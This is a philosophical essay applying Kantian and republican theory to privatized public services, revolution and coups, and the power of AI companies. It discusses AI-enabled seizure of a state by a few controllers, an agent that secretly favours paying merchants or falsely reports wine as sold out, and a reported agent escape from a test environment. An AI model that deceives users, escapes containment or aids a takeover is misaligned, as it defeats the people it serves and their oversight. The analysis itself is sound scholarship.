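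A better explanation is that the donors controlled whether the law passed. The voters had asked for it, but they got it only because the donors wanted it too. This explains why the case is disturbing without depending on what the lawmakers were thinking. It also brings Cordelli's case closer to Pettit's view, since he would object to the donors' power over the legislature even if they never used it.

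Cordelli recognises that nobody can inspect officials' reasons directly, so she proposes to judge them by whether officials work under institutions that make good reasons more likely, such as secure tenure, a duty of loyalty, and limits on lobbying and campaign spending. She also says that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that any developed democracy could meet suitable standards. Volokh answers that this shows only that governments can have some legitimacy, not that an actual government has enough or that a carefully regulated contractor would have less. Cordelli's proposal also raises the question of why the same rules couldn't make good reasons more likely inside a company.

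### Writing public duties into the contract

Volokh mainly argues that governments can answer critics' complaints about privatization by writing better contracts. A government can require a contractor to hold public hearings, open its records and accept a duty of loyalty. It can also reserve the right to overrule any decision and to end the contract without compensation. Firms that dislike the terms needn't bid. On this view, the failures of WorkOpts show only that its contract was badly written. Volokh asks critics to imagine a clever advocate of privatization who listens to each complaint and fixes it in the next contract.

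Both books address this argument. Dorfman and Harel accept that a private firm's employees could count as public officials if they met the two conditions, but they call the possibility "fantastic" because the firm would have to give up pursuing profit or the ideals it was founded to serve. Cordelli says governments privatize to save money and gain flexibility, and strict terms would defeat that purpose. She thinks few organisations would accept such terms, and that those that did would lose the independence that makes private associations valuable. If a firm did adopt every public duty, she would no longer call it private in the relevant sense.

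Volokh replies that the government should ask for bids and see who accepts. A firm that does whatever the government wants for a good price hasn't given up profit. On the independence of associations, Cordelli's own remedy is to hire more civil servants, who would also have to put their personal views aside at work.

Volokh imagines a company called Rent-a-Bureaucrat, which trains civil servants more cheaply than existing schools do and lends them to government agencies. They wear the agency's uniform, learn its ways and take orders only from its managers, with the same job security as other officials. The company keeps the part of their salaries that would otherwise have repaid their student loans. Its shareholders make money, and the arrangement seems to meet every condition for public provision in both books. Volokh finds that classification irritating, since most people would call the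 arrangement a successful privatization.

The example is consistent with the argument, because nobody's rights depend on the company's judgement. The company supplies trained people to the government much as the baker supplies bread. The argument is about discretion over other people's rights, and whether the person who has that discretion may use it for their own purposes, rather than about who owns a company or employs its staff. It therefore also rules out a public prison whose guards run it by their own rules, and it permits some arrangements commonly called privatization.

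Dorfman and Harel try to distinguish public bodies from contractors more firmly when they discuss independent agencies, such as a commission that oversees elections. Politicians can't direct the commission's decisions, so it seems to lack an integrative form. Dorfman and Harel still regard it as public, because its members hold a mandate from the citizens, while a contractor holds a right against them. Within the limits of the contract, a company may do what suits it even if the public would prefer something else. Volokh answers that a government could end a well-written contract tomorrow, but would have to pass a statute to overrule the commission. That is true of a contract the government can end at will, but a company that has to build an 800-bed prison will usually want some assurance that it can keep running it. Such an assurance is the kind of right Dorfman and Harel have in mind.

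### Whether anyone speaks for everyone

Volokh also doubts that officials ever act in everyone's name. If a friend buys you a present and tries hard to choose what you would have chosen, you still haven't bought it yourself. A government has to choose for millions of people who disagree with each other. Dorfman and Harel reply that an authority need only be sufficiently representative, and that people who disagree about a decision may still share a view about how to make it. Volokh thinks each such concession makes it less plausible that officials' acts are the citizens' own.

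Juries are another difficulty for Dorfman and Harel. Jurors are private people who apply their own sense of what is reasonable. They don't belong to a lasting community of practice, and a politician who told them what to decide would be tampering with the jury. Few people think this makes their verdicts illegitimate.

Harel raises a similar doubt about Cordelli's faith in democracy. He imagines a country in which cat lovers and dog lovers take turns winning elections and oppress each other whenever they are in power. Its laws all have majority support but don't express a will that everyone shares. Besides a majority vote, Cordelli requires that citizens aim at equal freedom, offer each other reasons and leave no group permanently in the minority. Volokh replies that American politics falls far short of these conditions, and that Cordelli is therefore comparing an ideal state with actual companies.

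If Volokh is right, public prisons are as hard to justify as private ones. But a Kantian needn't claim that an official expresses the will of every citizen. It is enough that she holds her power only to apply the law, with no right to use it for anything else. A trustee who manages a child's money is similarly constrained, since he doesn't express the child's will but may not spend the money on himself. Because citizens, unlike the child, are adults, they must also be able to change the law the official applies.

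This is enough to condemn a prison whose owner may decide, for his own reasons, which inmates go into isolation. Even if he always decided well, the inmates would be subject to his choice, much as a slave is subject to the choice of a kind master. So private imprisonment can be wrong regardless of its results, but not merely because a company employs the guards.

On this test, the Israeli prison is a closer case than Beinisch allowed. She found that the company would have wide discretion over inmates' daily lives, and that inspectors could often review its decisions only afterwards. But the law applied the criminal rules for civil servants to the company's staff, and Beinisch thought the courts could probably review the company's decisions as they review those of public bodies. The company therefore had no right to use its powers over inmates however it liked. The remaining worry is that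 it would have had a steady interest in using those powers to save money, with no state official present.

### How much a government contracts out

A single contract might pass this test and still be part of a pattern that does harm. The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks governments should judge each privatization separately, mainly on efficiency. Cordelli replies that this approach misses effects that appear only when a government contracts out a great deal.

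Cordelli describes three ways that contracting out public work can weaken a people's ability to govern itself. First, the government comes to depend on companies for essential work, and those companies can hire away its best staff with higher salaries or threaten to take their money abroad. Second, it loses control, because it stops learning what the work costs and how to tell good work from bad, and it may eventually have to pay another company to monitor the first. Third, citizens rarely deal with their government directly, so they take less interest in what it does. Cordelli thinks a few contracts may be harmless, but once contracting seriously threatens self-government, every further contract may be wrong, whatever service it covers.

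Cordelli acknowledges that whether any of this happens depends on facts. Volokh disputes some of them, arguing that people who can't paint a house can still tell whether the painters did a good job. Cordelli defends her citizen juries in a similar way, saying that a citizen may see that a history syllabus is biased without being able to write a better one. Volokh adds that public agencies and their unions also lobby for their own interests.

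The comparison with painters works for rubbish collection, where anyone can see whether the bins are empty, but less well for a prison or a welfare office. An inmate who complains of a beating may be lying, and a caseworker's file may record help that Cora never received. To check such things, a government needs people who know how the work goes wrong, which they mostly learn by doing it. It could run some prisons itself for this purpose and contract out others. The case against contracting out is therefore much stronger for a government that has lost its experienced staff than for one that still runs most of its own services.

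Efficiency may also be too narrow a test for services that involve little power over anyone. O'Neill (2023), in *Public Provision in Democratic Societies*, agrees with Heath that some privatization is harmless, but imagines a parent who gives each of four children an equal set of vouchers for the parent's time and attention. The vouchers might be fair and efficient, but they would be a poor way of showing the children equal love. O'Neill thinks public services, such as libraries, can likewise express citizens' equality in a way that cash or vouchers don't. This is a good reason to keep libraries public, but it concerns equality and community rather than independence. A company that ran a library wouldn't normally be deciding anyone's rights, so a Kantian concerned only with independence would have little objection to it until the government had contracted out many other services too.

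## Revolution and regimes founded by force

A government grants a contractor its powers, but a colonel who seizes power by force may become the government without any such grant. Kant holds that the colonel has committed one of the worst crimes possible, yet that everyone in the country must obey him once he has established his rule.

### Why subjects may not overthrow their ruler

Kant calls rebellion "the greatest and most punishable crime in a commonwealth" (8:299). He allows no exceptions, even when the ruler has broken the original contract and governed as a tyrant.

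Kant's main reason for denying a right to revolution is the same reason Ada and Ben had to go to court. If the king says a tax is necessary and most of his subjects say it is tyranny, each side is judging its own case. Somebody must make the final decision, and Kant gives that power to whoever already holds public authority.

Revolutionaries usually answer that they speak for the people. Kant thinks they can't, because subjects form one people, with an omnilateral will, only through the institutions that make law for all of them. If Ben and his friends destroy those institutions, they act as private persons and return everyone to the state of nature, where each faction tries to impose a constitution on the others. The main victims of this wrong are therefore people like Ada, who never authorised Ben to choose her government. Kant says in "Toward Perpetual Peace" that a tyrant suffers no injustice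 when his subjects depose him.

Kant thinks revolution is wrong even when it has good results. He says that the Swiss, the Dutch and the British won much admired constitutions by revolution, but that if they had failed, readers of history would think their leaders deserved to be executed. The leaders couldn't have known beforehand whether they would succeed.

Some of Kant's German contemporaries avoided the argument. *Kant and the French Revolution* (Maliks, 2023) describes republican writers such as Karl Heinrich Heydenreich, who held that a ruler who violates the basic laws of society has already dissolved the state, so people who then remove him aren't disobeying anybody. Kant would ask who decides whether the ruler has violated those laws. If each subject decides, the ruler has authority over a subject only as long as that subject approves of him.

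"Toward Perpetual Peace" adds an argument based on Kant's principle that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity (8:381). A people founding a state couldn't announce that it would use force against its ruler in certain cases, because it would be claiming power over him, and then he wouldn't be the ruler. The ruler, however, can announce that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, since he is strong enough to do it.

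This adds little to the first argument. As Maliks notes, the French did announce a right of resistance, in the Declaration of 1789 and again in the constitution of 1793. Kant can reply that a constitution with such a clause has no real head of state, but that only repeats the claim that somebody must have the last word. The ruler's announcement doesn't establish his rights either. Kant himself warns that a maxim can be made public and still be unjust, because people with far superior power have no need to hide their plans.

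### Obeying the winner

Kant holds that if a revolution succeeds, subjects owe the new government as much obedience as they owed the old one (6:323). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason is that the new regime is now the state authority. Kant also tells subjects not to investigate the origin of the supreme power in order to resist it (6:318–319). Historians may still study how a regime came to power, but subjects must obey it whatever the historians find.

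This follows from the argument against revolution, though it looks like a reward for crime. Ada had a duty to obey the king because she and Ben needed one authority to settle their rights, however his ancestors got the throne. The colonel's government may now be that authority. Ripstein writes in *Force and Freedom* that a rightful condition can't depend on the justice of its founders. If it did, there would be very few rightful conditions, since so many states began by force. In "Toward Perpetual Peace" Kant applies the rule even to the deposed ruler, who becomes a subject and may not start a revolt to get his throne back.

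Kant doesn't say when a coup has succeeded. Suppose a colonel holds the palace while parliament meets in another city and half the army hasn't chosen a side. He is a criminal, and anyone who helps parliament is defending the law. Two years later, the courts apply his decrees and the land office registers Ada's field under them. At some point in between, her duty to obey parliament became a duty to obey the colonel's regime.

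Maliks partly answers this by pointing out that, for Kant, controlling the state's means of coercion isn't enough to make a ruler legitimate. So the colonel doesn't earn obedience by winning a battle. He needs laws, and courts that decide disputes under them. But sensible people may still disagree for months about whether they have a government, with nobody to settle the question.

### What subjects and rulers may still do

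Kant requires subjects to obey only "in whatever does not conflict with inner morality" (6:371). He doesn't explain the phrase, but it presumably allows a clerk to refuse to write a false confession, as long as he doesn't fight the officers who come to arrest him. Parliament may refuse to give the government money (6:322), but it may not tell the executive what to do. According to Maliks, Kant thought legislators who never opposed the government were failing to protect the people's rights.

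Kant also allows subjects to complain in print. He rejects Hobbes's claim that a ruler can do his subjects no injustice. He thinks they have rights against the ruler that they can't give up, although they can't enforce them, and he calls freedom of the pen the only safeguard of these rights (8:304). His argument assumes that the ruler means well and has made a mistake, so he would lose information he wants if he silenced his critics. The argument doesn't apply to a ruler who knows exactly what he is doing to his subjects, because he would learn nothing from their complaints.

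Rulers have a duty to reform their states into republics, but nobody may force them to. They can also give up their power, even by accident, and Kant thought Louis XVI had done so. In 1789 the French king called the Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, because the crown couldn't pay its debts. Kant argues (6:341) that by leaving the people to take on these debts, Louis also gave them the power to make law, since they had to be able to stop the government from running up more debt through extravagance or war. His sovereignty therefore disappeared, so the National Assembly wasn't rebelling when it took over.

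Louis did not intend this. As Maliks points out, the king's letter asked only for advice and help, and the clergy and nobles could outvote the commoners. Maliks suggests that Kant may have been thinking of the royal session of 23 June, when the king promised not to borrow without the assembly's consent but kept a veto over its decisions. But the commoners had declared themselves the National Assembly on 17 June, so a promise made six days later can't have entitled them to do it. Kant seems to have been looking for a legal justification for a result he welcomed.

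Kant had no such defence for August 1792, when insurgents stormed the palace, imprisoned the king and abolished the assembly in the people's name. He thought the king's trial and execution were worse than murder (6:322), because a murderer breaks the law, but a court that claims to judge the sovereign makes it a principle that no authority is final. He thought it would have been better to kill the king without a trial and plead necessity.

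### Force without law

The rulers discussed so far, however bad, have been heads of states. But under barbarism, one of the four conditions Kant contrasts in the *Anthropology*, there may be no state to obey.

| Condition | Law | Force | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Despotism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barbarism | No | Yes | No |
| Republic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Related lectures add a fifth, savagery, which has freedom but neither law nor force, according to *Despotism*.

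Ripstein limits the ban on revolution by distinguishing despotism from barbarism, as *Ripstein, Kant and barbarism* (Bertram, 2010) explains. A despot may be unjust and oppressive, but he protects people's persons and property most of the time, so they must obey him and petition for change. Under barbarism, gangsters use the machinery of the state however they like. Nobody holds public authority, so people who rise against the gangsters aren't overthrowing a government. They are doing what Ada does when she forces Ben to join her under a court.

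This is close to Heydenreich's view, except that the ruler has to behave much worse before the state dissolves. Kant seems to have considered something similar. Beck's *Kant and the Right of Revolution* quotes a passage in which Kant rules out rebellion except in cases that can't arise within a civil union, such as assassination or the enforcement of a religion. The religious example is awkward because many governments of Kant's time enforced a religion in some way, and he didn't generally treat their subjects as free to rebel.

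Ripstein wants the distinction to show that Germans could rightfully resist the Nazis, but the Nazi regime had plenty of law in the ordinary sense. A commenter on Bertram's post pointed out that Hitler never repealed the Weimar constitution and took care to keep up an appearance of legality. Courts went on enforcing leases and debts between people the regime accepted as Germans. A Kantian therefore has to say that a government's enacting a rule isn't enough to make it law in the relevant sense. The regime's decrees stripped Jews of one right after another, and then it murdered them. A rule that leaves someone with no rights can't be a way of settling that person's rights, so the regime's victims faced force without law.

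That seems right about the victims, but it leaves open what their neighbours owed a court that was still enforcing the neighbours' leases. Bertram objects that a state may be despotic towards some people and barbaric towards others. He asks whether slaves in the United States before the Civil War had a right to rise up, and whether a white New Yorker had a right to join them. The philosopher Jon Mandle replies in the comments that a slaveholding society is certainly barbaric, and that the distinction shows which considerations matter but doesn't provide a formula. His reply answers the question about the slaves but doesn't settle whether the New Yorker had a right to join them.

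Varden, in *Leaving the State of Nature*, raises another problem for a view she once shared with Ripstein. Kant allows no rightful punishment in a state of nature, so if the Nazis' subjects were in one, it is unclear by what authority their countries later punished people who had taken part in the regime. Norway could rely on the authority of its lawful government, which had continued in exile, but Germany had no such government. Varden now treats the four conditions as ideals that no society matches exactly. A country that is mostly lawful may contain pockets of despotism or barbarism, such as the home of a violent husband.

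If Varden is right, the New Yorker's duty to obey the law depends on what the law requires of him. He should accept a court's ruling on his rent, which settles a dispute between him and his landlord. He has no duty to hand over a woman who has escaped from slavery, and he may help her fight off the man who claims to own her, because she is defending her own body. It is less clear that he may march on Washington, since he would be choosing a government for everybody else.

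The drawback is that people must judge for themselves which of the state's commands count as law, which Kant wanted to avoid. But he also thought that everyone is born with a right to be their own master. Reasonable people can tell without a court whether a woman is someone's property, even though they need one to settle where a field ends.

### The conscientious revolutionary

Bertram also asks about someone living in Madrid around 1950, under Francisco Franco, who had won power in a civil war. Franco's government censored and imprisoned its opponents, but it also ran ordinary courts. If it was a despotism, Ripstein's reading leaves its subjects little recourse except petitioning Franco, who was unwilling to hear them.

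Kant condemned revolution but supported the French one, and even took the enthusiasm of people watching from abroad as a sign of human progress (7:85). Christine Korsgaard's *Taking the Law into Our Own Hands* (2008) explains this apparent inconsistency by separating the duties of justice from the virtue of justice. The duties require people to obey the existing government, because it represents the general will and human rights can be realised only in a state. But a person with the virtue of justice makes human rights their own end. When the state violates those rights, the same commitment that normally leads this person to obey may drive them to rebel.

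Korsgaard holds that a revolutionary does wrong and has no right to revolt. Maliks reports her argument that even well-meant resistance is a kind of paternalism, since the rebel imposes a private view of justice on everyone else. Ripstein holds that someone who resists under barbarism wrongs nobody. Because of this difference, the resister may require others to join in founding a state, while the rebel in Madrid can't demand that anyone follow him. If the rebel loses, he also can't complain that the government had no right to punish him.

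*Freedom under the law*, a thesis on Kant's theory of justice, denies that the conflict can arise in the way Korsgaard describes. It argues that external freedom consists in the constraint of everyone's choice under universal law, so obeying the law can't take that freedom away. This argument works if "law" means law that binds everyone on equal terms. If "law" meant whatever a government enacts, the argument would imply that a slave who obeys the slave code is free, which is the opposite of what Kant says about slavery.

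Korsgaard's account describes many revolutionaries well, including some who knew they were doing something terrible. It is less useful for deciding whether to become a revolutionary. A fanatic may also believe that human rights require a coup, and he can't tell from his own sincerity that he is mistaken. But on Korsgaard's account, he at least has no authority over people who disagree.

### Taking power with AI

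A coup normally needs many people. Soldiers have to obey its leaders, clerks have to keep collecting taxes, and the coup may fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do most of this work, the few people who controlled them could take over a state without persuading many others to help. They might be company executives, army officers, or a president who had decided to rule without the legislature.

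While a group is trying to seize power by force, Kant's ban on resistance protects the existing state, not the group attacking it. Its members are private persons, however powerful their machines, and nobody is obliged to obey them. Engineers who refuse to run those machines and soldiers who defend parliament are upholding the law. The same is true if the group's leader is an elected president, because an executive who disperses the lawful legislature is rebelling against the state.

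The group also could not rely on what Kant says about Louis XVI, even if the government had already handed most of its administration to the group's company. Louis lost his sovereignty to an assembly that could claim to represent the people, whereas a company represents its owners.

A group might seize power by force within hours. If the right to resist ended with the fighting, most citizens would lose it before they knew about the takeover. But if controlling the means of force isn't enough to make a ruler legitimate, the group has to establish public laws and courts before anyone owes it obedience. Until then, people who resist are still resisting an attempt to take power.

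If the group publishes laws, lets courts apply them and protects everyone's person and property, but allows no elections, its rule is despotism. On Kant's view, its subjects must obey and may only ask for reform. If the group instead governs case by case, its systems freeze Ada's bank account or lock Ben up because a member of the group wants it, and no court could rule against them. This is barbarism, even if there is peace and Ada is richer than ever. AI could make it easier to rule this way. Past rulers needed general laws partly to tell thousands of officials what to do, but a group whose systems carried out every order separately might not need them.

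Even under the first kind of regime, Kant's peaceful remedies would be weak. A clerk's refusal to cooperate restrains a ruler only if he needs clerks. A ruler has reason to allow freedom of the pen if he needs it to learn what his subjects think, but a group with good enough surveillance would already know.

A Kantian can still distinguish between the group's commands. Whoever is in power, Ada and Ben need someone to settle their boundary, so they have reason to accept a court's ruling on it. It doesn't follow that Ada must help the group find its critics. Kantians who think citizens must actually share in making the law can add that the group has no authority to rule her, even if its courts are better than none.

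One objection to helping remove a group that dispersed an elected parliament is that anyone who led the rising would be choosing the next government for everybody. This objection is weak if the rising would restore that parliament, since the citizens had elected it. It becomes stronger as the old members die and people grow up who never voted for any of them.

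## Depending on the people who control AI systems

People can depend on an AI company even if it never overthrows a government. Suppose Ada sells beans with the help of a company's AI assistant, which answers her customers and plans her deliveries. The company closes her account, and within a month she loses half her trade. She might say that she was never independent, since the company could have done this whenever it chose.

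For a Kantian, Ada has lost a useful service but kept her independence, provided the company gives her what it owes her. The assistant ran on the company's computers, and she had no right to keep using them. Like the customer who bought the last carton of milk, the company has changed the circumstances in which she pursues her plans. If she had paid for the whole year, it owes her the remaining months, and it must return her customer records because they belong to her.

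Republicans can agree with her more easily. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's idea of domination to technology companies, mainly in advertising and social media. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems in healthcare and public administration. Maas calls the people who develop and deploy a system its "shapers" and argues that they dominate the people it affects for three connected reasons: the shapers make the important decisions, the systems are often too opaque for anyone to hold the shapers to account, and existing social structures make it hard for everyone else to challenge those decisions.

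These reasons explain well how a company comes to have power over Ada, but a Kantian also needs to know what that power lets the company decide. If the company can only stop helping her, it is deciding what to do with its own property. Her complaint is stronger if the company can direct things that are already hers, or if she can't deal with other people without its permission. The company may also settle questions for people who have never dealt with it.

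### Agents that use what is yours

In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called dots, which compete with Meta's agent, Muse. Dots can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A dot works through the user's own accounts, and OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots will find ways to help "before you ask". For example, a dot might find that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

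Dots can also pay for things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that the agent never gets the user's card details and that every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a method such as a fingerprint. But Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI wants agents to eventually have more control.

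Suppose Ada asks an agent of this kind to find good, cheap seed beans, and its maker has set it to prefer merchants who pay the maker a commission. The agent picks one of these merchants, Ada approves the purchase, and the beans are excellent and cost no more than anyone else's. The maker has still wronged her, because it used her order for its own purpose, which she had no part in choosing, much as the dentist used his patient's teeth. She approved the beans, but she believed the agent had chosen them for her. A supermarket that puts its own brand at eye level doesn't wrong its customers in this way, because the shelf belongs to the supermarket. English law makes a similar distinction, requiring an agent who takes a secret commission to hand it over to the client even if the client got a good bargain.

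Somebody has to set defaults, since Ada won't have said whether she cares more about price or delivery time, and choosing one doesn't make the company her master. As a seller, the company may pursue whatever purposes it likes, but when its agent spends her money, the company holds her powers on her behalf, as a trustee does. So a default is acceptable if it is an honest guess at what she wants and she can change it.

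A company might also set defaults for its users' own good. Suppose Ada wants a case of wine and the agent's maker thinks people drink too much. If the agent displays a message that it doesn't order alcohol, the company has only refused her a service, as a grocer who objects to drinking may refuse to sell wine. If the agent orders alcohol-free wine instead, or falsely reports that the wine is sold out, the company is treating her as the prince treated the shopkeeper who worked late.

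Republican theorists would object even if all of an AI system's defaults were perfect, because its maker could change them overnight. In Hamilton's small example of how such power affects people, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The comparison is strained, since the man would also lower his voice if his partner were in the next room. An AI agent with access to his bank account and email is a better example, because its maker could do him much more harm.

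A Kantian thinks the maker does no wrong until it misuses this access, but can still explain why the law should act earlier. Just as Ben does not have to assume that Ada will leave his hay alone, Ada does not have to assume that an AI company will be loyal, so she is entitled to a law that requires loyalty and gives her a remedy. Hamilton wants companies to show users why an algorithm recommended something and to make its suggestions easier to override, and a law about AI agents could require both.

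### What accepting the terms can do

If Ada hadn't agreed to the terms of service, the company would have no right to read her email or spend her money. Her agreement can be valid even if no other company offers better terms, just as a patient with only one promising treatment can still consent to it.

But Ada's agreement covers only the uses she agreed to. Many terms of service let the company change the terms later. Such a clause is a little like the contract Kant rejected, in which a labourer promises work without limit, though Ada is much better off because she can close her account. Still, the clause doesn't show that she chose any particular use the company adds later. A company that wants to start using her messages to train its models should ask her again.

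Hamilton doubts that people can protect themselves by leaving online services. Google collects data through email and document storage, so avoiding its targeted advertising would mean disconnecting almost entirely from the internet, which many people need for work. On a Kantian view, the difficulty of leaving doesn't by itself make users' consent invalid, but it gives a legislature a good reason to limit what companies may ask for. Hamilton also points out that someone who leaves social media still lives under politicians and laws that its remaining users helped to choose. A company can't answer that complaint by citing its terms of service, because the person who left hasn't agreed to anything. A Kantian would ask whether the platform deceived those voters or only showed them content, since people may try to persuade each other.

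For a republican, whether users keep control after they agree matters more than the agreement itself. Hamilton borrows Pettit's example of a drinker who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. The friend restricts the drinker's options without dominating him, at least if the drinker can get the key back. By this standard, a setting that Ada can change at any time protects her freedom far more than a document she accepted once.

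### Ripstein's argument for public roads

Suppose other households own all the land around Ada's field. She can still grow and eat beans, but she can't leave without crossing land whose owner may refuse. Ripstein argues in *Force and Freedom* that a state must therefore provide public roads connecting every piece of private land to every other. A landowner can usually rule out only particular purposes, such as grazing goats on his meadow. But when all the land is private, its owners can rule out every purpose that involves meeting someone further away. Two people who want to trade would need permission from everyone who lives between them. Ripstein thinks a neighbour who may decide whom you associate with is your master.

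Ebels-Duggan objects that Ada's immediate neighbours haven't cut her off from everyone, because she can still make agreements with them. If they won't let her cross their land, they only decline to give her something she needs for her plans, like the customer who bought the last carton of milk.

Pallikkathayil agrees with this objection. A parent who forbids a child to see certain friends claims authority over whom the child associates with. Ada's neighbours claim no such authority, because they only refuse to let her use their land.

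Ripstein could answer by treating roads as he treats poor relief. Ada never had a right to the milk, but she could have walked across the land if the law hadn't let other people fence it. A whole people could hardly authorise a law that might shut some of them in. This is probably the best defence of the roads argument, but Ripstein would be conceding part of the objection, because he would no longer be claiming that the neighbours take anything from Ada.

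Pallikkathayil instead justifies public roads by what citizens need as lawmakers. They must be able to tell each other how existing laws are working, compare views on their representatives, and reach food shops and schools. Depending on the society, this may require a postal service, public transport or public internet connections as well as roads.

### Whether AI services are like roads

An AI company that refuses to serve Ada hasn't taken away anything she could use before. If the older ways of doing business remain open, she is where she was before the company existed, and the roads argument gives her no claim to its service.

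But the older ways may disappear. Suppose the banks, clinics and wholesalers in Ada's district close their counters and phone lines and deal only with AI agents, all supplied by two companies. Ada then needs the permission of one of those companies to see a doctor or sell a sack of beans, even though each bank was free to choose how it deals with customers and nobody has taken anything from her. Anyone who accepts Ripstein's argument for roads should want the law to give her a right to reach the banks, clinics and wholesalers. The state could do this without owning the companies. English common law long required innkeepers and common carriers to serve all comers, and a legislature could put AI companies under a similar duty.

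The case is clearer if the public land office closes its counter and accepts claims only through a private company's agent, because the state itself has then made Ada's access to the law depend on that company's permission.

Competition would help in the same way that having ten donors helped Cora. Ada would be less likely to be refused by every company, though she would still have no right to be served. But if she ran a model on her own computer, she would own a means of dealing with others that no company could withdraw.

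Pallikkathayil's argument applies more narrowly to AI. If officials and lobbyists use AI to write and analyse bills thousands of pages long, voters without it may be unable to follow what their representatives are doing. The state might then have to provide AI, as it provides public libraries. But this would not give anyone a right to a shopping agent, and an older, cheaper model might be good enough.

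Sellers depend on these services too. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and it asks websites not to block agents by accident. Steele notes that some retailers ban agents. Suppose a shopkeeper's customers all start buying through agents. The customers ask for the cheapest flour, which is hers, but the agents skip her shop because she hasn't paid the company that runs them for a listing. On the Kantian view, the company wrongs the customers, whose money it is steering. It is hard to see how it wrongs the shopkeeper, who never had a right to their business. A republican can say directly that the company dominates her, and the shopkeeper would probably find that description more accurate.

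### Limits that companies set for themselves

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

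A company may limit its own products. If it decides not to build a more capable model, it takes nothing from Ada, even if she would have liked to use one. Several companies may also bind each other to such limits by contract.

The difficulty arises when the companies set the limit too high. If they agree that a model is safe enough to build and it isn't, everyone may suffer, including people who have never used AI. By choosing the limit, the companies have decided how much danger other people must put up with. They have no more authority to do this than Ben has to decide how much of his smoke may drift into Ada's bedroom. Ripstein writes that a private association has only the powers its members transfer to it, and no member has the power to settle other people's rights.

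OpenAI has often said something similar. In 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems, though the company didn't yet know how to arrange this. Its *Introducing AI Futures* says that no company or oligopoly should control the basic architecture of society. Altman and Brockman's OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for limits so that people keep control, and says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A Kantian would add that it matters which people keep control, since a few executives could have it while everyone else lost it.

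Until there is a law, somebody has to decide what limits to place on AI systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors as a result. It would be absurd to tell a company that it may not pause because it lacks public authority. The limits it sets are best understood as provisional, like Ada's claim to her field before there was a court. The company may act on them for now, but it has a duty to help bring about a law that would replace its judgement, and it can't rightfully resist that law on the grounds that it prefers its own limits.

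Hamilton gives a less dramatic example of a company making its own rules. Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton objects that the company removed a potential candidate from the ballot. A Kantian would be less troubled, because OpenAI withdrew a tool and Miller could still stand for office himself. But public law should settle whether a chatbot may be mayor. Otherwise, companies will settle it through their own policies. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* raises the same concern about private bodies such as Facebook's "Supreme Court", which reviews the platform's decisions about what people may post.

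### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, members of the US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

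Each bill would therefore take the final decision on dangerous models away from the companies. The bills differ in how much they would let companies decide before that point. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's July version, which relied on independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Such measures let the public see how a company judges risk, but the company still makes the judgement unless the government steps in. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to turning Altman and Brockman's proposal into law.

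A Kantian has a particular reason to welcome a statute. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If officials have no law to apply when they decide which models may be released, the executive is making its own rules, which Kant called a form of despotism. A statute would improve on this only if it defined what the regulator should treat as dangerous. A bare power to block models would move the decision from company executives to government officials without giving either a public rule to follow.

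Engineers at AI companies may understand the risks better than any regulator. A legislature therefore has reason to consult them, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people must bear, just as knowing more about smoke wouldn't entitle Ben to decide how much of it Ada must breathe.

American law also can't represent everyone whom American companies endanger. A dangerous model could injure people in Norway, who don't elect Congress. Hamilton wants supranational institutions, partly because companies that work across borders can escape control by any one country's citizens. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for a mechanism to connect national and international standards and says that the United States should lead. Other countries might reasonably follow an American standard for now, but for their citizens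 it would still be a rule that somebody else had made.

### A government that can't act without its supplier

Suppose the office that pays Cora's public support runs on one company's AI system. The office has let its experienced staff go, so nobody there can assess a claim by hand. When the contract ends, the company asks for three times the price, and Cora's payments stop while the two sides negotiate.

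The company may have done nothing wrong, since its contract was for a fixed period and it is free to ask for more. But the government has wronged Cora, because she had a right to its support and it made its payments depend on a private company's permission. A private buyer may take the risk that a seller will stop supplying it, since only the buyer's own plans are at stake, but a government that does the same puts other people's rights at risk.

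A republican would also blame the company's power. Maas argues that the developers of such a system dominate the people it affects even while it works well, and that making the system easier to explain wouldn't be enough to free those people. This seems right. Cora might learn from an explanation why the system rejected her claim, but she also needs an official who can overrule the system and a court that can overrule the official. If the company can change how the system assesses whether people are seeking work, it can change what Cora is entitled to without a vote in parliament.

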